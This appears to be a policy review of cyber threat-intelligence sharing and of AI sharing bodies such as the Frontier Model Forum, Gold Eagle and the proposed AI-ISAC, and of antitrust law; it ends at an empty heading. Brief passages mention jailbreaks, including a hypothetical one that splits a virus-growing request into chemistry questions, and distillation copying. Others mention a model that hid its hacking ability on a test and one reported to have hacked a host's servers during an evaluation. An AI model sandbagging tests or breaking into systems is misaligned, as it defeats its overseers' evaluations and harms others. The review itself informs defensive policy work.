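The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, an open volunteer group from 2020, described wider participation than researchers found on its AlienVault exchange. Sophos' *lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) says that "hundreds of volunteers" submitted indicators through the exchange. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition openly as researchers and counted the contributors. By July 2020 the coalition had admitted 738 people to its AlienVault group, but only 47 had contributed anything, and ten of them had supplied 90% of the indicators. Some volunteers had posted indicators in the coalition's chat instead, which may explain part of the difference.

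Contribution is similarly concentrated elsewhere. At PhishTank, where volunteers report phishing pages, the ten most active people made about 70% of the submissions. AIS also came to depend on a single platform. Jin and colleagues examined ten public sources of data in the STIX format and found that two had supplied about four-fifths of the 10.4 million entries. One of the two, AlienVault, collects from many people, so the four-fifths figure measures concentration among platforms, not contributors.

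What people chose to receive also differed from what they said they wanted. Buyers in Bouwman and colleagues' 2020 study said they wanted accurate intelligence, but when interviewers pressed them, they seemed to mean small lists that produced few false alarms. They worried much less about threats that a list missed, and few measured either problem. Their greater concern about false alarms makes some sense, because false alarms take up analysts' time immediately, while a missed attack may go unnoticed. A manager at a company that runs other firms' security described phoning a customer at 2 a.m. about an alert that turned out to be false, and said this happened very often.

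### Reasons to share and to withhold

Personal trust is probably the most important reason for sharing. None of these studies ranks the reasons on a common scale, so this judgment relies partly on how groups behave. In *Sharing is Caring*, Chi (2022) found that threat analysts preferred direct messages and trust groups to social media, although Chi planned a larger follow-up survey. The vetted groups' entry rules also suggest that trust matters most.

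Reciprocity seems to be the next strongest reason to share. Many groups, including the Cyber Threat Alliance, require it, while AIS doesn't and has had trouble getting participants to contribute. But a motive that a group has to enforce is presumably weaker than one that needs no enforcement. Regulation comes third, because regulators' advice persuades banks to join a center but doesn't make them send it anything. Reputation is probably last for most companies. It matters to security firms that want credit for their research, but FS-ISAC still receives reports even though it hides senders' names by default.

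A company's reasons for withholding depend on what it would be sharing. For indicators, the biggest obstacle is probably that companies lack the time or have nothing new to send. Most of the coalition's members only read what others posted, even though sharing didn't require them to admit to a break-in. The non-federal bodies that GAO interviewed in 2023 also named limited funding and resources more often than any other obstacle. The next biggest obstacle to sharing indicators is probably getting nothing useful in return, followed by fear of leaks. Bouwman and colleagues suspect that some members held back because strangers might leak their indicators or other firms might make money from them.

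Legal advice is a weaker reason than these to withhold indicators, at least in established groups, which mostly kept sharing when CISA 2015 lapsed. These groups can also manage some legal risks fairly easily. Palo Alto Networks' *The Challenge of Cybersecurity Frenemies and Collaboration* quotes Michael Daniel as saying that the Cyber Threat Alliance opens every meeting with an antitrust statement, and that members don't discuss products, prices or future plans. Embarrassment is the weakest reason, because an attacker's address reveals little about the company that shares it.

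For accounts of break-ins, embarrassment and fear of leaks probably become the main reasons to withhold, followed closely by legal advice. This ranking is less certain because researchers can't count the accounts that companies never send.

Some companies also withhold information because they sell it, and better legal protection wouldn't change that. *Sharing Is Caring* (Jesus, Bains and Chang) observes that specialized businesses produce nearly all threat feeds and have a commercial interest in not publishing what they know in time to stop an attack.

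### How little the feeds overlap

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of indicators. A company would need only one feed if feeds mostly repeated one another. Li, Dunn and colleagues tested whether they did in *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), collecting 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. Their sources included public lists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, through which hundreds of organizations shared data.

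The address feeds were sorted by type of threat. Among addresses listed for scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for those listed for trying to guess passwords, and over 97% for the other four types. Feeds from 2016 gave similar results.

Expensive feeds overlap just as little. In the 2020 study, Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, on average only 2.5% of a group's file hashes, 2.8% of its addresses and 4.0% of its domains appeared on both lists.

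Low overlap between vendors' lists suggests that each vendor sees only a small part of what attackers do. If vendors found indicators at random, the share of the first vendor's list that also appeared on the second's would estimate the share of all indicators the second had found. In a sample from late 2018, the larger list contained 13% of the smaller one, so the larger vendor would have found about 13% of all indicators. Vendors don't search at random, however, so the true figure is higher if they look in different places and lower if they both find mainly the easiest cases.

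Li and colleagues tested scanning feeds more directly, using a network of about 16 million mostly unused addresses, where unexpected traffic stands out. In three months, 20.7 million addresses appeared to scan the network, and the feeds together listed under 2% of them. Even among addresses that probed more than 10,000 of the network's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%. This low coverage is less serious than it sounds, because many scanners look for old flaws that a well-maintained company has already fixed.

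More recent work also finds large gaps. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media posts in several languages. Each of the six public feeds it was compared with lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of those indicators. When the system and a feed both listed an indicator, the system listed it first only 18.7% of the time, so social media mostly adds new indicators rather than earlier reports of known ones.

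*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) estimates how much each kind of source helps defenders of critical infrastructure. Security companies' openly published research added 29.6 percentage points of coverage to the other free sources. Without that research, US-CERT was the most useful remaining source, with coverage of 27.8%. This somewhat supports the value of the government's public alerts, despite the problems with AIS.

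The 2026 infrastructure study didn't test expensive paid feeds, but it argues that they would add little because Bouwman and colleagues found little overlap between vendors. This inference is backwards, because if two lists barely overlap, nearly everything on the second is new. The second list might still be useless to a particular company, but low overlap can't show that.

### Errors and delays

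Some of the data is wrong. Li and colleagues found that 33 of the 47 address feeds listed at least one address that had been unreachable on the internet for the previous week. In 13 of them, such addresses made up more than 1% of new entries. More seriously, 21 feeds listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox. A company that automatically blocked every address in such a feed could cut its staff off from services they use every day.

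Jin and colleagues found different errors in the STIX data, which ran from October 2014 to April 2023 and contained about 6 million distinct entries. Of the entries meant to name an attacker, 19% named a malicious program or a technique instead. More than 90% of the data consisted of simple indicators. Only 0.09% of the indicators in the older version of STIX came with a rule that a defender could load into a detection system, so recipients would have had to write the rest of the rules themselves.

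The table shows how late the information was. Most of the comparisons use VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with dozens of antivirus products and records when it first received each one.

| Information | Compared with | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses scanning the internet | The network of unused addresses | Median of one to three days for most feeds, almost nine for one |
| Web links in STIX data | VirusTotal | None for 72%, which appeared the same day or earlier |
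| First sample of Mirai, which hijacked devices such as cameras | VirusTotal | 43 and 55 days in the two sources that had it |
| First sample of the WannaCry ransomware | VirusTotal | 96 and 109 days in the same two sources |
| Indicators on both paid vendors' lists | Whichever vendor had it first | More than a month on average |

The figure for paid vendors is rough because it comes from only 44 indicators. The other figures probably understate the true delay, because an attack can begin before VirusTotal or anyone else notices it. Many phishing pages last only hours, so even a link shared the same day can arrive too late.

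Bouwman and colleagues saw something similar when they visited 250 domains from the COVID-19 coalition's blocklist over five days in May 2020. They visited each domain within four hours of its being listed, and 71% were already unavailable. A late file hash is more useful than a late domain because it can still help a company find an old infection.

### Whether sharing prevents attacks

The coalition's blocklist is the best available test of whether shared data gives people protection they would otherwise lack. Google, through its browser warnings, or the companies that manage domain names had acted against 58.4% of the list's 46,832 domains before the coalition listed them. For the other 41.6%, the coalition was either the first or the only one of the three to act.

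The coalition did much better on the threat it was set up for. The list was ahead for 74.9% of domains with pandemic-related words in their names. But such domains made up only 2.6% of the list, a smaller share than domains containing "whatsapp".

The coalition's quality checks caused much of this drift. To avoid blocking innocent websites, it normally listed a domain only if at least ten of VirusTotal's scanners had already flagged it. This rule kept errors low but excluded the new information that volunteers were best placed to provide. Only about 5% of the domains that members submitted through AlienVault reached the list, and security companies supplied nearly everything else on it. Most members had stopped taking part by the time the coalition let them check domains themselves.

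Even so, the list clearly gave more protection to users of Quad9, a free service that blocks lookups of malicious domains. Quad9 had at one point been blocking only 30% of the listed domains, but after it began using the list in May 2020, it blocked almost all of them. A company with good commercial antivirus software would have gained less, since several antivirus products already recognized most of the domains. The study also can't show how many users would have visited a malicious site without the list.

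None of these studies shows fewer successful attacks among organizations that share data. Li and colleagues say that understanding the true value of threat data requires studying how companies use it, which outsiders rarely get to see. Tostes and colleagues had data from inside one large company, but they measured how often indicators turned up there, not whether finding them prevented attacks.

A fair test of whether sharing helps would give some companies access to a sharing center at random and make the others wait. Without random assignment, the comparison would be skewed because members often have larger security teams, which prevent more break-ins but also notice more of those that happen. The test would also have to be very large. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious break-in each year and sharing reduces this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual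 5% significance level, researchers would need about 10,800 companies in each group, which is about twice FS-ISAC's whole membership.

A center could more easily count how often its alerts led members to find an intruder their own tools had missed, but members would have to report what they did with each alert, including embarrassing cases in which the intruder had been there for months.

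## Sharing bodies for AI, from the proposals of 2018 to the exchanges of 2026

The evidence that sharing prevents attacks was at least as thin in February 2018, when 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report describes how criminals and governments could abuse AI. It also discusses what the AI field could learn from computer security, and mentions ISACs as one way for rival companies to exchange sensitive information. By 2026 two exchanges were operating in the United States, neither of them mainly for reporting AI failures. Six developers share information about dangers to and from their models through the Frontier Model Forum, and a federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle handles software flaws that people find with AI.

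### Early proposals

The 2018 report was about AI misuse. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to AI failure, recommending that developers share more information about AI incidents, including with one another. A company that did this alone would risk looking less safe than competitors that shared nothing, the same problem the retailer with the stolen card numbers faced.

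In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators published an AI policy roadmap. They asked congressional committees to explore whether the country needed an AI-focused ISAC to connect AI companies with the federal government.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) borrowed from the way CERT/CC handles software flaws. Under this proposal, if a developer's testers learned that a new model could break into computer networks without help, they would tell a central coordinator, which would pass serious reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defenses. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, everyone waits for the maker to fix the flaw. Here there may be nothing to fix, because a competitor's next model will probably have the same ability, so the early warning mainly gives defenders more time.

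That October, MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE list, began an initiative to collect accounts of AI incidents. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the accounts with a trusted group of contributors.

In January 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released a playbook for JCDC, its program for planning defenses with companies. The playbook explains how JCDC's partners can voluntarily share information about security incidents and flaws in AI systems, which legal protections apply, and what CISA will do with a report. It gave companies a procedure for using an existing channel rather than creating a new organization. CISA asked partners to suggest improvements.

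### The AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure industries. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

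That makes it hard to say who should belong, and the plan's wording fits either of two designs. If the members are mainly AI developers, the center could be small and its members could easily pay for it. They would share threat information and brief the government, which could then warn everyone else. If the members are the power companies, banks and hospitals that attackers might target with AI, there could be thousands of them. Most already have a sector center, and many would struggle to pay another fee.

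The center was still being planned in February 2026. Nick Andersen, then the top cybersecurity official at CISA, said at an industry event that a draft memo with several options was under government review and that there was no timeline. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him as calling it "a pre-decisional memo". There seems to have been no public launch announcement since.

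Andersen said the design needed care because the government didn't want to duplicate what private groups were already doing, or to create a center so unsatisfactory that the industry would later form "a separate, parallel group". But the largest developers had signed their own sharing agreement nearly a year earlier. An AI-ISAC would have to offer them something the agreement doesn't, such as government intelligence or a way to reach infrastructure companies. The sector centers' experience suggests that government intelligence may not be enough, because companies have complained since 2001 that it is late and vague.

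### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to establish secure ways to share information about AI safety. On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share such information. It had spent the previous year working with the firms' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover and what legal protections it needed.

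The Forum had also tried some less formal sharing. When Anthropic published several ways of getting around models' safeguards, and OpenAI published reports on people who had abused its products, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance similarly warn one another about forthcoming research. This kind of sharing is a relatively easy way to begin, because the company has already decided to make the information public.

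The six companies in the exchange are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer. Members can share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that make a model less safe or secure or stop it from working as intended. Examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
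- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who might be responsible, how they attack, and ordinary threat indicators such as addresses.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Only the first two have close equivalents in cybersecurity. The third is probably the hardest for a company to share. A developer that warns others about what its new model can do may reveal how far ahead it is, whereas a bank that warns another about an intruder doesn't reveal what products it is developing.

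The agreement deals with this partly by restricting how recipients can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum permits nine uses, all related to safety or security, whereas the Traffic Light Protocol controls only who may see a report.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats, including by building profiles of attackers |
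| Safe development of models | Change how it trains models, for example by generating artificial examples that address a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for a particular threat |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including simulated attacks |
| Safeguards | Improve defenses against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study AI safety and make independent tests possible |
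| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting odd behavior, unauthorized access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair flaws in its own systems |

Suppose a member finds that its model will give instructions for growing a dangerous virus if the user presents the request as a series of harmless chemistry questions. It shares the prompts with the other five. Each recipient can try them on its own models, add them to its regular tests, and write thousands of variations to train its next model to refuse. It can also search its records for users who have tried the method. It can't use the prompts in an advertisement comparing its model's safety with the sender's, because that isn't on the list of permitted uses.

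The rules are harder to apply to a capability of concern. If the same member reports that a new training method made its model much better at finding software flaws, a recipient is allowed to use the report to design tests but not to build a better hacking model. But the people who read the report can't forget it, and some of them may also help decide what their company works on next. The sender would have trouble proving that a competitor had broken the rules, so it will probably describe the capability and leave out how it arose. That may be enough for others to know what to test for.

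### What the members say they exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could be made with good or bad intentions. A question about how a toxin affects cells could come from a medical student or a poisoner, so companies have good reason to compare how their models answer.

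The Forum said in May that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This may well be true, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a company can easily test a prompt it receives. But neither document says how many reports members exchanged, how quickly they responded or what any company changed as a result. Outsiders also can't tell whether all six companies contributed or two of them supplied nearly all the reports, as happened with many of the cyber feeds.

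Some of this secrecy is necessary. A public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, and naming the company behind each report would discourage reporting. But the Forum could publish the number of reports in each category without revealing anything dangerous. It could also publish the share of its members that contribute, as the retail industry's center does. With only six members, that figure would be useful partly because it might embarrass someone.

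The group's small size should make free-riding easier to notice than in a large center. Researchers find new jailbreaks often, so members can see if one of them never sends any. A dangerous new capability may appear only when a company trains a new model, so the other members can't know whether a company that reports none has found none or is withholding something. The repeated-exchange example therefore suggests that members will share jailbreaks more freely than warnings about capabilities. The warnings also reveal more, which is a further reason to withhold them.

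In February the Forum said it would test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and would set up channels with governments where needed. It also plans to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish and to make its procedures compatible with future incident-reporting systems. In May it was still working on all this. Adding members would help most with jailbreaks, since an attacker blocked by six companies can go to a seventh. It would also mean trusting more people with information that current members may already be reluctant to share.

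### Model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The copying method is called distillation. A developer sends a large number of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often distill their own large models into smaller ones, which is legitimate. The dispute is over "adversarial" distillation, in which an outsider distills a model in violation of its owner's terms of service.

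Someone copying AI models by collecting their answers has reason to spread the questions over many accounts. Suppose the copier wants three million answers and uses 3,000 accounts, 1,000 at each of three companies. Each account asks only 1,000 questions, which may look like the work of a busy programmer. If one company discovers that its 1,000 accounts share a few payment cards and a block of internet addresses, it can tell the other two what to search for. These clues are much like the threat indicators that banks exchange, and they reveal little about the sender's mistakes.

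The three companies also have a stronger commercial reason to share information about copying than to share most safety information. A cheap copy of one company's model takes customers from all three, so a company that helps a competitor stop the copying gets some of the benefit. In terms of the earlier example, r is fairly high. Sharing can then be worthwhile even if nobody would notice a company withholding information. This makes the report plausible despite its anonymous sources, but it makes the exchange weak evidence that the companies will tell each other about dangers that don't reduce their sales.

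Copying a model through distillation only partly fits the agreement as the Forum first described it. In 2025 the Forum said the exchange was narrow and concerned major risks to national security and public safety, including biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The companies can reasonably connect copying to safety, because a copied model might lack the original's safeguards. They can also call it unauthorized access, one of the threats the agreement covers. But much of the damage is commercial. The Forum's May brief, published five weeks after the Bloomberg report, doesn't mention distillation.

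Legal protection for sharing is also less certain here than for an ordinary cyberattack. Merely breaking a product's terms of service doesn't count as a threat under CISA 2015, so the act might not protect companies that exchange information about a copier who did nothing worse. A copier that used stolen accounts would be a clearer case. This uncertainty has added to the argument over antitrust protection for AI developers. Using the Forum against Chinese companies also makes it less likely that any of them will ever join it, even to share jailbreaks.

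### The order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, the government would set up two new information channels, both voluntary for companies.

One of them covers what new models can do. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the officials to choose those partners. A company that runs power stations might then be able to use the model to search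 its own software for flaws before attackers can use anything similar.

This has a lot in common with the 2024 proposal for disclosing dangerous capabilities, though it covers only hacking. It depends on developers believing that they won't suffer for being open. The order rules out using this process to require a license or advance approval for new models. But The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that in June the administration made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and its Mythos models because of security concerns, then relaxed the restrictions weeks later. Developers therefore know that the government they are voluntarily briefing can also stop them from selling a product, a power CERT/CC never had over software makers.

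The other channel is a clearinghouse for software flaws. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the National Security Agency, CISA and the national cyber director. On July 14, the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already operating under the name Gold Eagle.

### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle deals with ordinary software flaws that people find with the help of AI. The software doesn't need to contain any AI, and could be a web browser, a bank's payment system or the program that controls a water pump. AI has increased the number of reports, which can overwhelm the people who check them.

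Reports enter through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), the online platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. According to a spokesperson for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE, software, some of it using AI, then analyzes and ranks the reports and sends them to CERT/CC, which may start the usual disclosure process (Cybersecurity Dive, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). A White House official described a team of engineers from government and industry who also help rank and fix the flaws.

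Suppose three companies use AI to examine the same pump software and submit 300 reports that describe 40 different flaws. Gold Eagle's software would combine the duplicates and discard any that aren't real. A flaw that lets a stranger stop the pumps over the internet would go near the top of the list, and one that requires a key to the control room near the bottom. CERT/CC would contact the maker about the serious ones. The engineers might help write a fix, especially if the software is open source and its developers are volunteers, but the maker would normally still have to release it and every utility would have to install it. Gold Eagle can't order the maker or the utilities to act. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a means of coordination, not a directive to fix flaws.

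Sector centers can help vulnerability information reach individual operators. WaterISAC, the water industry's center, says in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it is taking part in the clearinghouse and will pass useful information to its members, who can also apply to join directly. A small utility can then learn about a flaw in its pumps without following another government program.

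Gold Eagle also aims to prevent duplicate work. If participants say what they are scanning, two companies needn't both spend money searching the same software. This depends on participants revealing their plans in advance, which isn't normally part of existing disclosure programs.

Gold Eagle launched six weeks after the order, while the AI-ISAC had no timeline after six months. Gold Eagle was much easier to start because it could use CERT/CC's platform and established disclosure process, and everyone involved already knew what a software flaw was. An AI-ISAC has to decide who its members will be and what it will share before it can start.

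### What the experts doubt

Several security specialists told Cybersecurity Dive in August that they doubted Gold Eagle could do all this. Most had some stake in the matter. Alex Stamos, who thinks the private sector is doing well enough without a new government program, is the security chief of a company that checks AI-written code. Dan Lorenc runs Chainguard, which has its own project, Athena, for coordinating the handling of flaws. IBM and Red Hat have a similar project, and so does the Linux Foundation.

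Lorenc considers the worry about false reports "probably a bit outdated", because people have learned to use models such as Mythos more carefully. But in 2026 the PHP security team had to work through far more useless reports than reports of real flaws. Specialists with the best tools may well be sending better reports, but volunteers also have to read the reports that everyone else sends.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, sees value in a clearinghouse that checks reports before they reach software developers and sends the fixes to everyone affected. But she thinks CERT/CC has too few analysts for a program of this size. AI can sort the reports, but if people still have to review them, the reports could wait for weeks or months. CERT/CC was already turning away some valid reports for lack of staff, and its normal deadline for publishing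 a flaw is 45 days.

Many flaws will never reach Gold Eagle, because people usually report them directly to the software's maker. Moussouris points out that researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like, so coordination works only on "the people inside the tent". She thinks it could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Lorenc expects people to turn to Gold Eagle mainly when a flaw needs national coordination. The PHP2Shell flaw arguably did, but when three organizations reported it to PHP soon after Gold Eagle began, the small group handled the embargo among themselves.

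The more flaws Gold Eagle collects, the more attractive it becomes to spies and criminals. An intruder who broke into VINCE might find unrepaired flaws in hundreds of products. Officials said at the launch that they were still creating a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks. PHP's maintainers had trouble keeping just two flaws secret among a fairly small number of companies, so preventing leaks could be very hard.

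The specialists also questioned why the Treasury was in charge. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains the Treasury's interest. But software makers and researchers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and know people at CISA, while the Treasury has few such relationships. Stamos would prefer that CISA rehire the staff it lost and repair its partnerships with companies. CISA does help run Gold Eagle, and its fact sheet describes the system as a way to handle more reports within the existing disclosure process. That makes the Treasury's role less of a problem for someone reporting a flaw, who still deals with CERT/CC, but it doesn't provide any more analysts to handle the reports.

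According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find. A White House official said at the launch that CISA 2015 makes Gold Eagle possible and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Congress extended the act in September, so Gold Eagle has never operated without it and the official's claim is untested. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's note from September 2026, suggests that contracts or government policies could provide some protection if the act lapsed.

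*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) also says the act protects companies from liability when they deploy defensive measures. That seems to overstate the act's liability protection, which doesn't cover such measures. Companies that rush to install fixes therefore take some legal risk as well as a technical one. For example, if a hospital installed an urgent fix from Gold Eagle and the fix shut down its appointment system, patients could still sue.

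There seem to be no public figures on what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House said at the launch that it was receiving and ranking flaws, but didn't say how many. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". It could start by reporting how many flaws makers had fixed and how long each stage took. The number of reports received would be much less informative. In the government's Automated Indicator Sharing program, such totals rose and fell by millions because of single contributors.

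### Where an AI incident would go

People could easily mistake Gold Eagle for a place to report AI misuse or failure because its publicity emphasizes AI. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* warns companies that even an ordinary break-in should be reported through the existing incident channels. The table shows where several events would most naturally be reported in the US, leaving aside any legal duty to report.

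| Event | Likely channel |
|---|---|
| AI finds a flaw in the software that runs water pumps | Gold Eagle |
| An attacker uses AI to break into a water utility | The Water ISAC and the agency CISA |
| A prompt defeats the safeguards of several companies' models | The Frontier Model Forum, if a member finds it |
| A competitor copies a model through thousands of accounts | The Frontier Model Forum, for its members |
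| A fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails to a bank's customers | FS-ISAC for the emails |
| A bank's AI agent deletes live accounts | Possibly MITRE's initiative |

The evidence in the fraudster's case is split between members of two exchanges. The bank has the emails, and FS-ISAC can warn other banks about them, but only the chatbot's developer can see what the fraudster asked for and which accounts were involved. The developer could tell other developers through the Forum if it considered the case serious enough, but the bank isn't a member and wouldn't hear about it unless the developer contacted it separately. An AI-ISAC that included both developers and infrastructure companies could combine the bank's information with the developer's.

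The government is still considering how to learn about such attacks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, says that on November 12 the "Super Intelligence Force" discussed standards for AI developers and encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' concern that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure companies without CISA, the agency that already knows many of them. The task force would be asking companies to volunteer information about their own break-ins, which cyber sharing organizations have always found the hardest kind to get.

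## The dispute over antitrust protection for AI developers

AI developers compete with each other, so their lawyers want to know whether the law protects the information they share. CISA 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share cyber threat indicators, but Congress wrote it to address ordinary computer attacks. A bill from July 2026 would add an exemption for AI risks. Most of the public argument has been about another part of the bill, which would let developers agree to delay their models.

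### Four items under existing law

Whether CISA 2015 covers a piece of AI information depends on a chain of definitions, now in the U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* (2024). They all concern protecting computers and data from unauthorized efforts to harm them, so they fit some kinds of AI information much better than others. Even a "security control" means something that protects a system or its information from such an effort.

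Suppose an intruder logs into a developer's network with an engineer's stolen password and tries to copy a model. The developer then sends its competitors the intruder's IP address and the name of the hijacked account. The act easily covers this sharing, whether the intruder wanted a model or a customer list.

Suppose a jailbreak prompt gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The safeguard it defeats protects the public from the model's answer, not a computer from an attacker. The developer's systems keep working, and the prompt exposes no secret data. A lawyer could argue that the prompt harms the system's integrity by making the model break its developer's rules, but a court might not agree. The case would be much stronger if the prompt made a bank's chatbot reveal other customers' records, or made a model write software for attacking hospitals.

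The act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service or licenses, but someone copying a model through distillation might use business accounts, which have different contracts. The developer would still have to show an effort to harm a computer system or its information, and each account only asked questions and received answers. The best argument is probably that distillation harms the information's confidentiality, since the copier is trying to extract something the developer keeps secret.

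Suppose a developer shares an account of a model that recognized a test and hid how good it was at hacking. There was no attacker, and the model didn't damage anything. The developer could call the test a security control and the deception a flaw that defeats it, but that seems a stretch. An account of a model that broke into someone's computers would fit better. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

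Specialists disagree about how much the act covers. According to an article in Just Security, it doesn't cover the current risks from AI. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant research that developers share. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance thinks the definitions can be read broadly but need updating, and the four examples mostly support that view. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) restates the act's protections, but an agency's playbook can't extend them to jailbreaks.

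### Exchanging facts and agreeing to wait

An exchange that falls outside CISA 2015 may still be legal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification.

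Developers that exchange jailbreaks should do well under the rule of reason because each still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. Warnings about a new model's abilities are riskier because they may reveal to competitors what a developer is about to sell. Developers could reduce that risk by leaving out prices and release dates, much as the power industry's research institute promised to do in 2000.

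An agreement to slow down development is different from an agreement to share incident information. Suppose three developers each spend $500 million a month on their next model, mainly because each fears losing customers to the other two. If they all agree to wait six months, each saves $3 billion, and customers have to keep using older models. The developers may be worried about safety, but companies that only wanted to save money could make the same agreement.

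Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, and that a coordinated pause could count as one. A developer that pauses on its own runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement, but its competitors can carry on. A pause that competitors would trust needs firm commitments, a way to check compliance and consequences for cheating. These would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed.

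Safety might not be an adequate defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The ruling is a serious problem for companies that want to compete less for the sake of safety, but it matters much less to companies that exchange jailbreaks, because they can argue that they are competing as hard as before.

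Even a company with a good defense may not want to face an antitrust suit. A plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses, and state attorneys general can sue whatever federal officials think. Developers also now have less official guidance. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, ProMarket reports, the agencies began asking for comments on new ones. CEI, a free-market research group, urged them to cover AI safety, but as of August the agencies had issued nothing on the subject.

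Developers have a few other options under existing law:

- They can ask the Justice Department to review a plan, as the power industry did, but a review often takes months.
- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements to restrict output, and Just Security's article considers its formal procedures a poor fit for urgent problems.
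- A state could authorize the cooperation, as Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, propose. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to conduct that a state clearly authorizes and actively supervises, so the state would have to keep watching what the companies did.

In the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right for most exchanges of information, but the argument is much less reassuring about a joint pause in development.

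### The bill of July 2026

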